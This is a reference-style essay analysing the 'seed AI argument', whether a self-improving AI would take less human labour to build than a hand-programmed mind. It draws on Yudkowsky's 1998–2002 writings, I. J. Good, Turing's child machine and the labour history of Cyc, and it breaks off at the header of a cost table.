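# The seed AI argument: whether an AI that redesigns itself would be cheaper to build than one programmed by hand

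## What the argument claims

A seed AI is a computer program that can understand and redesign itself. It starts well below human ability, and its makers expect it to take over its own development. The seed AI argument concludes that writing such a program is the cheapest way to reach human-level AI, and in particular cheaper than having people program a whole mind by hand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and later a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, put the argument forward in the late 1990s. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: seed AI*, a message to a mailing list, said that he had invented the term, and he explained it as an AI that understands and can rewrite its own source code (the text that programmers write).

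Human-level AI means a system that can do roughly the range of mental work people do. An office assistant, for example, may reconcile accounts, calm an angry customer and learn a new filing system, all in the same week. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but it isn't human-level because it can only do arithmetic.

Hand programming means building a capability by having people write its rules, knowledge and algorithms directly. In tax software, for example, someone who has read the tax code writes a rule for each deduction, and someone edits the rule when the law changes. An earlier version of the seed AI entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum, gave two more ambitious examples: Watson, IBM's quiz-playing system, and Cyc, a long-running project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer as formal statements. Both improved because people changed the source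 code.

Recursive self-improvement happens when a system improves itself in a way that also makes it better at making further improvements. A student who memorises fifty French verbs has improved, but one who finds a better way to memorise has also sped up all later study, including the search for better ways to study. The student's progress is eventually limited by a brain that no study method will alter much. A program can, in principle, open and edit the files that are its closest equivalent to a brain.

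A hypothetical example of seed AI is a program that sorts a household's receipts. It detects that it keeps filing pharmacy bills under groceries, reads the part of its own code that does the filing, identifies why the method fails, and writes a better one. Later it also rewrites the part of its code that finds faults.

### Four ways a program can get better

Writing on self-improvement often doesn't distinguish between four things the receipt program might do: learn, speed itself up, redesign how it works, and design a successor.

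The British statistician I. J. Good defined learning in a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). By his definition, an organisation with an aim learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. In what he called "learning of type II", experience also improves the method of modification. An ordinary spam filter learns only in the first sense. It makes fewer mistakes after its owner corrects a few, and its criteria for spam change daily, but the routine that adjusts them stays as the programmers wrote it. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called such processes "weakly self-improving" because the improver stays the same while the material it works on grows. He put human culture in the same class, since knowledge has accumulated very quickly while human brains have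 hardly changed.

A program that speeds itself up does the same job by the same method in less time. The standard example is an optimizing compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions and makes them run faster. A compiler is itself a program, so one can run it on its own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives illustrative figures for what would happen, with a gain of perhaps 20% on the first pass, 3% on the second, and nothing after a few more. The gains would stop because a faster compiler finds the same improvements sooner but does not find new ones.

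Redesign changes the method a program uses. For example, the receipt program might stop matching shop names against a list and start reading what the customer bought. To do this on purpose, it needs some grasp of what its code is for. Yudkowsky's example is a stack, a pile of items from which a program always takes the newest first. Programmers can store a stack as a linked list or as an array, and a program that can redesign itself has to recognize that these two quite different structures serve the same purpose. Merely rewriting code is much easier. Yampolskiy pointed out that some computer viruses rewrite themselves to escape detection but don't improve in any other way.

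Finally, the program could write a separate successor and hand over to it. This is hard to distinguish from redesign, since little of the original code survives after enough rewriting, and Yampolskiy suggested treating recursive self-improvement as the attempt to make a different system that serves the same goals better. The difference still affects cost, because a successor may need to be built, taught and tested from scratch, while redesigning a part keeps the rest of the system.

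The seed AI argument requires the program itself to do the work of redesigning itself or building successors. Yampolskiy distinguishes direct recursive self-improvement, where the system makes all the modifications, from indirect improvement, where human scientists build better AI using steadily better software. Indirect improvement can go very far and still take any amount of human labour.

### The argument in five premises

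The division into premises that follows is this reference's own reconstruction. Yudkowsky's texts supply the ideas; the wording and the numbering are not his.

1. Programming human-level intelligence by hand would take an enormous amount of human labour.
2. Evolution needed so long to produce human intelligence because it designs blindly, so its timescale does not bind a designer that understands what it changes.
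3. A program far simpler than a human mind can begin to improve itself usefully.
4. The program's improvements compound enough that people need not do the rest.
5. No other route is cheaper.

Conclusion: writing the seed is the cheapest way to human-level AI.

Premise 1 sets the cost that a seed AI has to beat. Premise 2 answers the objection that a shortcut is unlikely because evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky replied in 2002 that evolution is design-and-test with a designer of zero intelligence. Mutations are random, the test applies to whole organisms, and two changes that help together but harm separately will almost never arise together. Human engineers routinely make such coordinated changes. In 1959, Good had similarly called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" compared with selection under intelligent control. The premise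 also suggests that evolving a mind inside a computer would be expensive, because that process would be blind too.

Premises 3 and 4 carry the saving, and a little algebra shows how they depend on each other. Let H be the person-years needed to program the whole mind by hand and S the person-years needed to write the seed. Let a be the share of the remaining work that the program does for itself, and V the extra labour of supervising it, which means checking its changes, running tests and undoing damage. If the seed counts as progress towards the finished mind, H − S remains to be done, and the seed route costs

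S + (1 − a)(H − S) + V.

This is less than H whenever a(H − S) is greater than V. Premise 3 is the claim that S is much smaller than H, and premise 4 is the claim that a is close to 1.

In an invented example, programming the AI by hand would take 10,000 person-years, the seed program does 90% of the work that remains once it is written, and supervising it takes 500 person-years. If the seed takes 1,000 person-years to write, the whole project takes 2,400. If the seed takes 8,000, the project takes 8,700, only 1,300 fewer than programming by hand, although the seed is just as good at taking over the work. So the argument can fail even if self-improvement works, if writing a program able to improve itself takes most of the work of programming a mind by hand.

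By 2002 Yudkowsky himself was worried about this. He warned that self-improvement yields little until a working general intelligence exists, that getting one to work would be a heroic feat, and that recursive self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI". This weakens the conclusion less than it might seem to, because the cheapest of several routes can still be very expensive. But it raises serious doubts about premise 3, because "far simpler than a human mind" has to mean simpler to write, and a short program can take decades of research to find.

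Definitions also differ on how large a has to be. In the current LessWrong wiki entry, the seed starts from minimal intelligence and rewrites itself up to human level without human intervention, which sets a at 1. Yudkowsky's 2002 account, which is easier to believe but implies a smaller saving, has the programmers do nearly all the improving at first, while the program's contribution grows from almost nothing.

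The argument needs premise 5 because premises 1 to 4 compare only two routes, and they could all be true while a third route beat both. One candidate is older than the argument. In a 1950 passage that Yampolskiy quotes, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed programming a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain had so little mechanism that programming one would be easy. Like a seed AI, Turing's child machine starts small, but it grows by learning and does not need to examine its own code.

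### How this differs from Good's intelligence explosion

Many readers know the idea of self-improving AI from a different claim, which Good published in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), three decades before Yudkowsky's texts. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

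Yudkowsky's seed AI argument concerns the cheapest way to get a machine to its designers' level, whereas Good asked what happens once a machine surpasses them. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be exceedingly expensive. He expected it to contain a vast artificial neural network, which people would teach much as they teach a child, by reward and correction. An engineer objected that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a merely average machine would be uneconomical, but replied that for perhaps double the cost one could probably have an ultraintelligent one.

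In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good describes people first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby, at many times the expense. A small further percentage gets them a baby Newton. They then educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it for a "far more economical" successor. Self-design therefore saves money only after people have paid the full cost of reaching human-level ability. Good was blunter in his 1959 lecture, where he said that probably no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came near the critical size for an explosion. This comes close to denying premise 3, although Good accepted premise 2.

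An explosion could therefore happen without a cheap seed AI. People might spend forty years and a fortune on the first human-level system, by hand programming or some other method, and it might then improve itself very fast. The seed AI argument could also be right even if Good was wrong about the explosion. A modest program might take over most of its own development and reach human level with a fraction of the expected labour, then improve very slowly because each further step was harder than the last.

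The two claims are logically independent, but evidence for one bears on the other because both depend on returns on improvement, meaning how much further improvement a given improvement makes possible. In a later paper on Good's thesis, Yudkowsky made the returns from reinvesting intelligence in better intelligence the key issue. He had also argued in 2002 that if intelligence has basic design limits, it would be an astonishing coincidence for them to centre on the human level. This suggests that returns strong enough to bring a program up to that level would take it further. That seems right about natural limits, but progress might still slow near the human level, because up to that point a program can draw on methods and examples that people have already worked out, and beyond it there are none to copy.

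### Cheaper in labour, in money or in time

"Cheapest" can refer to human labour, money or time, and the method that needs the least of one may not need the least of the others. Labour here means person-years of design, programming, testing and supervision. Money covers wages, machines and electricity. Time is the wait until the system works.

Good's figures are mostly hardware costs. In 1959 he gave a rough figure of $100 million for the machine that would start the intelligence explosion. In 1965 he estimated that simulating every neuron in a brain might cost $100 billion, at ten dollars per neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up even a small fraction of that before seeing the machine work. Such a project might employ few people and still be ruinously expensive. The same could be true of a seed AI that tried out millions of versions of itself, since somebody has to buy the computing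 for each trial.

Turing assumed that educating his child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If the lessons also had to run at a child's pace, the project would need little programming and only one or two teachers, but it would still take about twenty years. In 1959, Good also guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years away. He allowed a factor of one and a half either way, which gives a range of roughly thirteen to thirty years.

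Yudkowsky also noted that a project with an impressive early result might attract the funds for a far larger computer, which would save time but leave the amount of labour about the same. Adding hardware does not count as recursive self-improvement under Yampolskiy's definition, because running on more machines does not make a program better at improving itself.

Premises 1 and 4 are about labour, so the conclusion follows from them only if "cheaper" means needing less labour. Restating it in dollars would require the price of the computing that replaces the programmers, and restating it in years would require knowing how long the program takes to make each round of changes.

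## How the argument was first made, 1998 to 2002

In September 1998, Yudkowsky set out the design of a seed AI in a web document called "Coding a Transhuman AI", where "transhuman" means above the human level of intelligence. One of its alternative titles was "The Art of Seed AIs". Yudkowsky (1998) announced the document in a mailing-list message, *SITE*, and described it as about half complete at 210 kilobytes, or roughly 35,000 words. The finished sections covered the AI's model of the world, its goals, its reasoning about itself, and compilers that could process their own code.

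The document began with a dispute about what would happen after AI reached human level, not about the cost of getting there. Max More, a philosopher and transhumanist, had written that he was sure people would eventually reach human-level AI, but doubted that it would lead at once to anything drastically more intelligent. Yudkowsky tried to list the properties of a seed AI that bore on More's doubt, and the list grew into the document.

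Yudkowsky (1998) replied briefly to More in *Singularity Analysis*, a companion essay. He expected a self-improving program to get stuck when it had to understand its own architecture, the overall plan of what its parts do and how they fit together. Once it understood that plan, the program could write new abilities for itself instead of only making its existing parts run better. In what he called a guess, based on a rough model of how intelligence, efficiency and computing power affect one another, he placed this obstacle below the human level and predicted that a program that got past it would pass quickly through the human range. He conceded repeatedly that More could be right.

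If that guess is right, people have to develop the program until it understands its own architecture, and the program then does almost all the rest itself. In the formula given earlier, a (the share of the remaining work that the program does for itself) is then close to 1. But S, the labour of writing the seed, has to include all the work up to that point, and a program that understands its own architecture might not be small.

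Yudkowsky gave a reason why a program might take over its own programming before it matched people at other things. A large part of the human brain evolved for vision, but no part evolved for code, so people have to work through it by abstract reasoning. He suggested that an AI could have a "codic cortex", a module for perceiving code as directly as people perceive objects. This is a plausible reason for a program to be better at coding than at, say, conversation, but it does not show that the module would be easy to write.

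He was much less sure how much computing power would be needed. He wrote that a crude imitation of the brain's methods might need a hundred times the brain's computing power, but that a tenth of the brain's power might be enough if human programmers turned out to be more efficient than the brain's own wiring process. These estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, too wide a range for anyone to have budgeted for the hardware.

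### A billion dollars, by intuition

Two months later, in a mailing-list discussion that seems to have been about self-replicating machines, Yudkowsky claimed that he could build a transhuman intelligence for the price estimated there. Eugene Leitl, another contributor, took the low end of that estimate to be about $1 billion. He asked how Yudkowsky would do it for that amount, and on what schedule.

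Yudkowsky replied in November 1998 that his estimate was a "Pure Intuitive figure", based on how many programmers and how much time it would take to do everything listed in "Coding a Transhuman AI". He offered no schedule, and remarked that the last program people ever need to write would probably be the largest and most complex. The width of the range reflected how far he could "change the rules of the game". A seed AI would be a "quick kill". If that proved impossible, he would fall back on a series of ways to make people more intelligent, from software that pools their judgements to brain surgery.

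If a programmer cost $100,000 a year (an assumption made here, not Yudkowsky's) and the project spent nothing on machines, $1 billion would pay for 10,000 person-years, or a thousand programmers for ten years. The $1 billion was the low end of the estimate, so in 1998 Yudkowsky was thinking of one of the largest software projects ever attempted. The estimate was for a transhuman intelligence, but he expected the program to pass through the human level quickly, so reaching human level would have cost nearly as much.

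In his reply to Leitl, Yudkowsky gave no price for programming a mind by hand, so the reply can't show that a seed would be cheaper. In August 1999 he went further, writing that nobody can make an AI work unless it modifies itself. If that were true, hand programming would fail however much was spent on it, and there would be no need to compare costs. In the same message he called coding a transhuman AI "as close to impossibility as I care to flirt with", so he could believe that a seed was the only route without believing that it was cheap.

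Another list member, Emlyn O'Regan, raised a problem that affects the cost of supervision. He had asked what environment a seed AI would operate in, and Yudkowsky had answered in June 1999 that code was the richest environment anyone had found. In a response that Yudkowsky quoted in a later message, O'Regan argued that a program that optimises itself needs a definition of "optimal" from outside its code.

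A program can easily measure improvements in its speed, because it can time itself. But to test whether its reasoning has improved, it needs problems with known answers or a person to judge its attempts. In the formula, the work of providing these is part of V, the work of supervising the program. This work may grow as the program improves, since harder abilities are usually harder to test.

### The Plan to Singularity

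O'Regan had also asked in June 1999 whether Yudkowsky had started building. Yudkowsky hadn't, and said he first needed massive hardware, volunteers who could write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community. He said he was designing a programming language to help bring these about.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, turned this into a full programme. By "the Singularity" he meant the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He worked backwards from the seed AI, asking at each point what would have to exist first. The main stages were these:

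1. **A programming language.** Flare would store programs and data in one format that other programs could easily read and annotate. Yudkowsky thought this the easiest stage and one that he could hand over to somebody else.
2. **A shared AI architecture.** Aicore would supply general abilities such as planning and the analysis of causes. Outside developers would add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis. The first version would not be able to alter itself or learn new subjects on its own.
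3. **A self-optimizing compiler.** After some years of use, Aicore would have modules that understood programs well enough to translate between any two languages, including the machine code that processors run. It could then read and optimise all of its own code.
4. **The seed.** A research team would rebuild the best version of Aicore as Elisson, the AI described in "Coding a Transhuman AI". They would explain every part of it to the program itself, from the low-level code to the reasons behind the design.

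Elisson, the seed AI, was to come last. Yudkowsky thought that even a late version of Aicore, able to rewrite much of its own code, would probably end up highly optimised but unable to do scientific research. He expected that getting from there to Elisson would still take an immense amount of first-rate human thought.

He also wrote that AI which is not a seed is "considerably easier" to build than a seed AI, because its programmers can take shortcuts, such as giving it knowledge it has no way of learning and parts it can neither understand nor modify. This seems to conflict with his message of August 1999, in which he claimed that an AI that doesn't modify itself can't work at all. The two statements are compatible if the easier systems are useful but stop well short of human level. Even so, a program that can redesign itself takes extra work at the start, so it is cheaper overall only if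 its ability to redesign itself saves more work later.

The plan included a way of saving labour before the seed existed. Aicore's first job would be to help people write and debug ordinary software, including later versions of Aicore. Yudkowsky imagined that a language with some basic reasoning built in could replace a thousand programmer-years of slightly different low-level procedures with one set of high-level instructions. This only requires the AI to be a good tool, not to redesign itself.

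### What the plan would cost, and when it would finish

Yudkowsky wrote that coding a mind was "likely to be a huge project", even if designing a self-improving mind proved easier than evolving an ordinary one. He thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, so he proposed spreading the work. The core would be open source, so anyone could read the code and contribute to it, and companies would develop the rest because they could sell it.

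Using volunteers reduces what the project pays, but not necessarily the labour it takes. Yudkowsky compared a private company with ten full-time developers to an open project with one developer and a thousand volunteers. The open project would cost its sponsors much less, but if each volunteer gave two hours a week, the volunteers would contribute about fifty person-years of work a year, five times as much as the company's staff.

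He planned to set up a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to run the effort, and estimated what it could do at different levels of funding.

| Funding | What Yudkowsky expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| About $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on the language and one on the AI architecture |
| About $10 million | Full-time teams, which could take both as far as necessary given enough time, and perhaps a minimal start on the seed |
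| About $100 million to $1 billion, or more | Research on the seed itself, with enough money to finish |

He warned that even the order of magnitude of these figures was a guess. They seem to be yearly budgets, because he checked the lowest level against what a similar institute had spent in one year. If so, a ten-year project could cost as much as $10 billion, so his estimate had not fallen since 1998. That total also leaves out the volunteers and the companies.

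Elsewhere in the plan he thought that a couple of dozen people could probably finish the whole project, given unlimited time. Twenty-four people working for forty years would put in 960 person-years, less than a tenth of what $1 billion would buy at the wage assumed above. Some of the gap is the extra labor needed to finish sooner, and some is work that outsiders would do for free.

Person-years may also be the wrong unit for what Yudkowsky considered scarce. If the project needs an idea that nobody has had yet, doubling the number of programmers won't halve the time it takes. He quoted a remark by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky hoped that 0.3 Manhattan projects and one Drexler would now be enough. (Eric Drexler had made nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual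 molecules, widely known.)

Yudkowsky set a target date of 2010 for AI, though he thought 2005 would be better. He feared that nanotechnology would lead to weapons capable of destroying humanity, so he thought AI had to come first. He gave even odds that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. If progress continued at the rate at the time and nobody made a special effort, he expected AI around 2020.

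His schedule covered only the early stages. A version of Flare stable enough for AI work would take one to two years, and an Aicore that did something impressive would take two to three. He did not expect many users within four years, which he admitted made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". That left six years until 2010 for everything else, including the seed. He called all the development times wild guesses and thought it pointless to schedule the later stages, so the 2010 date reflects when he needed a seed AI and is almost no evidence of how long one would take.

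Yudkowsky's fallback, in case nanotechnology arrived first, was for researchers to design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The AI would make up for its lack of intelligence by searching through many more possibilities. Yudkowsky was unsure whether this could reach human level. If it could, computing would replace some of the most difficult design work, so the project would need less labour but might not cost less money.

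### A smaller team

Yudkowsky had dropped much of the plan within about a year of publishing it. In May 2000 he announced a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in *SITE*, writing, "The theory of general intelligence has arrived" (Yudkowsky, 2000). He was more cautious in another notice of the release, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, where he said he expected to extend the paper considerably. The Singularity Institute was founded that July.

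Yudkowsky then added a note to the top of the plan, in a copy last modified in April 2001. He wrote that much of the plan was obsolete, that an AI industry might be unnecessary, and that a private research team would now design the seed AI in three stages. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in the new version of the paper, and said this understanding might allow a team to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. The old plan would remain as a fallback if the problem proved harder than expected.

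This is the closest he came in these years to saying that a seed would be cheap. He had thought a mind too complex for any one project, and now he thought one private team might build it. But the note gives no new figure, and he had changed his view because he had a better theory, not because a program had begun to improve itself. The note also changes where the saving would come from. In the original plan, people outside the project would have done much of the work. For a small private team to manage without them, the seed had to be much easier to write or had to take over the work much earlier.

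### Intelligence has to come first

Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence" around 2002, and it came out in 2007. It is the most careful of these texts, and it rules out one way a seed AI could have been cheap to build. In Part III, he says that seed AI is "not a workaround" for the problem of general intelligence, meaning that a team can't write an unintelligent core and wait for it to make itself intelligent.

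His reason is that redesigning something requires understanding it. A weak intelligence can understand only small or simple parts of any complicated system, including its own code. At first it can improve only small parts of itself, and only where the programmers have supplied a clear measure of success. This measure is the outside standard O'Regan had asked about in 1999.

The receipt program described earlier shows the difference. Suppose it has to decide how similar two shop names must be before it treats them as the same shop. It can try a hundred settings and keep the one that misfiles the fewest receipts, because its programmers have told it to count misfiled receipts. But to think of ignoring the shop names and reading the list of purchases instead, the program needs some idea of what a receipt is and why anyone would sort them.

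The core also has to be more or less complete. Yudkowsky describes intelligence as a set of specialised parts that depend on one another, like the organs of a body, which can't work without a heart. A first AI could have crude versions of the necessary parts, but it would need all of them, and he warns that "primitive" does not mean architecturally simple. If he is right, S can't fall below the cost of a rough version of every part. That depends on his theory of intelligence, though. If one fairly simple method can produce most of the parts, the seed could be much cheaper to write than he supposed.

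Part III also divides development into stages, which he calls epochs, according to who is doing the improving.

| Epoch | What the AI contributes | Effect on human labour |
|---|---|---|
| First | It speeds up code, as an ordinary optimizing compiler does | No noticeable saving over a programmer with a compiler |
| Second | It understands a handful of its parts and improves them | No significant saving, though its work is a sign of progress |
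| Third | It may take over a significant portion of the work | Some saving, but overall progress still depends on the programmers' creativity |
| Fourth | It makes roughly the same kinds of improvement as the programmers | A larger saving, though the programmers are still better at it or have more time for it |

People lead in all four. The theory also includes a later period in which the AI leads, but by then it is already a capable programmer.

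He did expect some help early on, because programs don't get bored and can put enormous effort into small improvements that no programmer would bother with. These improvements would make the AI better, but they save less labour than they seem to, because having a program make an improvement saves no person-years if nobody would have paid a person to make it.

Part III also argues that if people can build an AI and improve it to roughly human level, it would be strange if that AI could never learn to improve its own code, since people had already solved the same problem. This is a good argument that seed AI is possible, but it shows very little about cost, because it applies only after people have paid for human-level AI. Yudkowsky adds that an AI can start improving on people's work before it equals them in everything. The saving depends on how much earlier it can start.

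### The strong reading and the weak reading

These texts support two different claims about labour.

On the strong reading of the argument, people write a small core with little or no intelligence, and the core does nearly all the remaining work of reaching human-level intelligence. Building a seed AI would then take a small fraction of the labour of programming a mind by hand.

On the weak reading, people must first build a complete but primitive general intelligence, then do most of the improving themselves for a long time. The AI does a growing share of the remaining work by improving itself. This route may still be cheaper than hand programming, but only because it saves work in the later stages.

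Invented numbers show how far apart the two readings are. Suppose again that hand programming would take 10,000 person-years and that supervision takes 500. On the strong reading, the seed might take 500 person-years to write and then do 95% of the remaining work. The whole project takes 1,475 person-years, about 85% less than hand programming. On the weak reading, the primitive intelligence might take 5,000 person-years. The program does none of the next 2,000 person-years of work, a fifth of the following 1,500, and four-fifths of the last 1,500. That adds up to 1,500 person-years, so the project takes 9,000, or 10% less than hand programming. If supervision took 2,000 person-years, the project on the weak reading would take 10,500, more than hand programming.

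Yudkowsky never fully held the strong reading. In 1998 he expected the program to take over quickly once it understood its own architecture, but he also thought that getting it that far would be a gigantic project. The note added to the plan lowered his estimate of the size of that project, and in the 2002 text he gave up the idea that a takeover would come early or cheaply. The strong reading has lasted better in summaries of his idea. LessWrong's *Seed AI* describes a program that needs no human help and gives the key to success as creating "adequate starting conditions". If those conditions include a working general intelligence, creating them accounts for most of the cost.

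The weak reading also makes a seed AI project hard to fund. Its sponsors pay extra from the start for a design that the program can understand and modify, but the design saves no significant labour until the third epoch. If the project runs out of money before then, they will have spent more than they would have on an ordinary AI of the same ability.

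## How much human labour each route would take

In 1950, Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program a mind by hand. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and thought that about sixty people working at that rate for fifty years, or 3,000 person-years, might finish the job "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket".

The job was to write a program that could play the imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing said he would be surprised if this took more than a billion binary digits of storage, at least when the human competitor was blind, because he supposed that the brain uses most of its storage for visual impressions. Sixty people each writing a thousand digits a day would produce about 1.1 billion digits in fifty years working every day, or 750 million working 250 days a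 year. His figures are consistent with each other, but the billion is a guess.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, thought a billion digits was probably too low. He still found the labour estimate believable, because programmers now have much better tools than Turing had.

Later figures for ordinary software allow a rough check on Turing's rate. Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, used Cocomo II, a formula fitted to records of many past software projects, to estimate that a program of a million lines would take about 5,600 person-months, or 470 person-years. The recommended team is 142 people working for about three years, at a cost of $89 million. Each person would produce about nine lines of working code a day. If a line has forty characters of eight binary digits each (an assumption made here), that is about 2,900 digits a day, nearly three times Turing's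 rate.

By this measure, Turing's estimate of 3,000 person-years isn't an enormous amount of labour. It would produce about 6.4 million lines of code, and Omohundro put Windows Vista at 50 million. If labour rises in proportion to length, Vista would have taken more than 23,000 person-years, so software companies could have supplied the labour for Turing's project several times over. Either a mind needs a far longer program than Turing supposed, or the main difficulty is that nobody knows what to write. Premise 1, that programming human-level intelligence by hand would take an enormous amount of labour, needs better support than his estimate.

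### Teaching instead of programming

Turing wanted "some more expeditious method" than sixty people typing for fifty years. He suggested the child machine described earlier, and assumed that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

Hall compared teaching a child program to raising a child, which takes some fraction of an adult's time for twenty years. He put this at less than 1% of the labour of direct programming. Even a full-time teacher would spend only twenty person-years, about 0.7% of the 3,000 needed for direct programming. Somebody also has to write the child program, and Hall did not estimate how much labour that would take. He thought the program might be fairly short, but that writing it seemed to need a cleverness that had eluded researchers for fifty years.

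He also had an argument that doesn't depend on these figures. Adults can still learn, draw inferences and form new concepts, so a program for an adult mind has to include those abilities. If people can write those abilities at all, they might as well write them first and let the machine learn the rest. The child program would then be one part of the adult program and couldn't take more work to write than the whole.

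The argument is weaker if a machine can learn well only once it knows a great deal, because people might then have to enter most of an adult's knowledge by hand before the teaching could start. Turing hoped for a nearly empty child machine, but he also considered one that would start with much more, including a complete system of logic whose definitions and propositions would take up most of its storage.

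Teaching could take more labour than Hall's figure for two other reasons. First, a teacher may convey information slowly. Turing pointed out that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment receives no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. If each conveys one binary digit and the teacher gives one every second, a billion digits would take nearly 140 working years. He therefore wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language as well. Second, he didn't expect the first child machine to be a good one, so an experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another. If every trial took a full twenty person-years, 150 trials would take the 3,000 person-years that direct programming needs, though the experimenter could presumably spot most bad designs much sooner.

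A child machine, unlike a seed AI, need not redesign itself. Turing said that the rules a machine changes as it learns are of a "less pretentious kind" than the rules that govern its learning, and compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States. When a child machine learns badly, a person has to find the fault and design a better machine. In a seed AI project, the program is supposed to do that work itself. If most of the labour of building a mind is entering knowledge, a child machine could save most of it without reading its own code. That would count against premise 5, that no other route is cheaper.

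### Forty years of Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to give a computer common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat, an American computer scientist, started it in 1984 with Mary Shepherd, and people were still adding to it when he died in 2023.

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the work was done. A staff member reads a sentence such as "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" and asks how a reader knows that the head is the horse's. The answer is that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff member makes this as general as possible, perhaps "animals have heads", and writes it in formal logic, then adds related facts, such as that a horse has only one head, keeps it for life and doesn't share it with another horse. Somebody checks each statement by hand before it goes in.

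A well-chosen general rule can save a lot of this work. Telling Cyc that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing, would take about a hundred million statements. The staff instead gave Cyc the biologists' classification of species and one rule, that two groups don't overlap unless one belongs to the other. Lenat and Marcus say such generalisations reduced the project from a trillion person-hours to a few million.

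Lenat's estimate for Cyc is 2,000 person-years over four decades, for tens of millions of hand-written assertions. This is the best available figure for labour, because Lenat ran the project throughout. It also fits his description of a fifty-person team working for forty years. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) points out that outsiders can't check the size of the knowledge base, because it is proprietary.

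The amount of money spent on Cyc is less certain. Liu's essay *Cyc*, written as an obituary for the project, gives totals of $200 million and 30 million rules. Cycorp, the company that owns Cyc, reports spending "hundreds of millions" over more than three decades, including $100 million in the first decade. But Lenat's *CYC* (1995) counted only about a hundred person-years up to then, so Cycorp's figure for the first decade would imply $1 million per person-year. Liu's total works out at $100,000 per person-year, which is easier to believe.

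Cyc is also relevant to the rest of the seed AI argument, because Lenat planned to enter only part of its knowledge by hand. He would "prime the pump" with a million hand-written axioms, and from the mid-1990s Cyc was to gather more knowledge through language understanding and machine learning. He thought that a machine learns only at the edge of what it already knows, so it needs a large stock of knowledge before it can learn more by reading. This makes Cyc something like a child machine that starts out knowing a great deal.

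By 1995 Cyc had its million axioms. Lenat wrote that the project was moving towards the point where learning could take over, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. The project then took about 1,900 more person-years of work, or 95% of the eventual total. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Liu's judgement that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough and "it never came".

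The program helped its builders with one tool that suggested how far they could generalise a statement, for instance from horses not sharing a leg to physical objects not sharing parts, and another that warned them when a new statement seemed to contradict an old one. Even so, their rate of work rose only modestly. Up to 1995 the staff entered about 10,000 axioms per person-year. If Liu's total of 30 million is right, they averaged about 15,000 after that. These rates are crude, since one general rule may be worth thousands of particular ones and much of the later work went into other parts of the system.

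One of those other parts was reasoning. A general method for drawing conclusions from Cyc's logic was so slow that it timed out on more than a million queries in a row. The team eventually switched it off and relied instead on special-purpose reasoning programs, of which they had written 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked experts how they did it quickly, and often wrote another program based on the answer. New uses therefore kept adding work beyond entering the facts.

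Cyc did find some practical use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing after an organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and so presumably knew each other. This shows some common sense, but it is far from human-level AI. Liu found no evidence that Cyc had general intelligence.

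It is hard to say how much more labour would have been enough to finish Cyc. In 1986 Lenat estimated that it would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice as much. The project took 2,000 person-years and produced roughly a hundred times his minimum number of rules, but it still wasn't finished. If its method can work at all, programming a mind by hand takes more than 2,000 person-years, perhaps far more. If the method can't work, no amount of labour would have completed Cyc, so we can't estimate the labour required from it. Even sympathetic judges don't treat it as nearly done. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a "magnificent experiment" that he had never managed to use. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, wrote that getting machines to represent common sense and reason about it "still must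 be done".

So there is decent evidence for premise 1 if "enormous" means thousands of person-years. There is no good upper limit.

### A simple cost model

The effect of self-improvement on labour is easier to see with the earlier formula cut down to two shares. Let D be the person-years that direct programming would take. People must do a share s of that work before the program can help. Afterwards they do a share h of what remains, and the program does the rest. Human labour is then

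sD + h(1 − s)D.

In the earlier notation, sD is the labour of writing the seed and h is 1 − a. We leave out the labour of supervision for now.

The table uses Turing's 3,000 person-years for D and sets h at 10%. The shares are invented, so the results are only illustrative.

| Share people must do first (s) | Person-years before the program helps | Person-years afterwards | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
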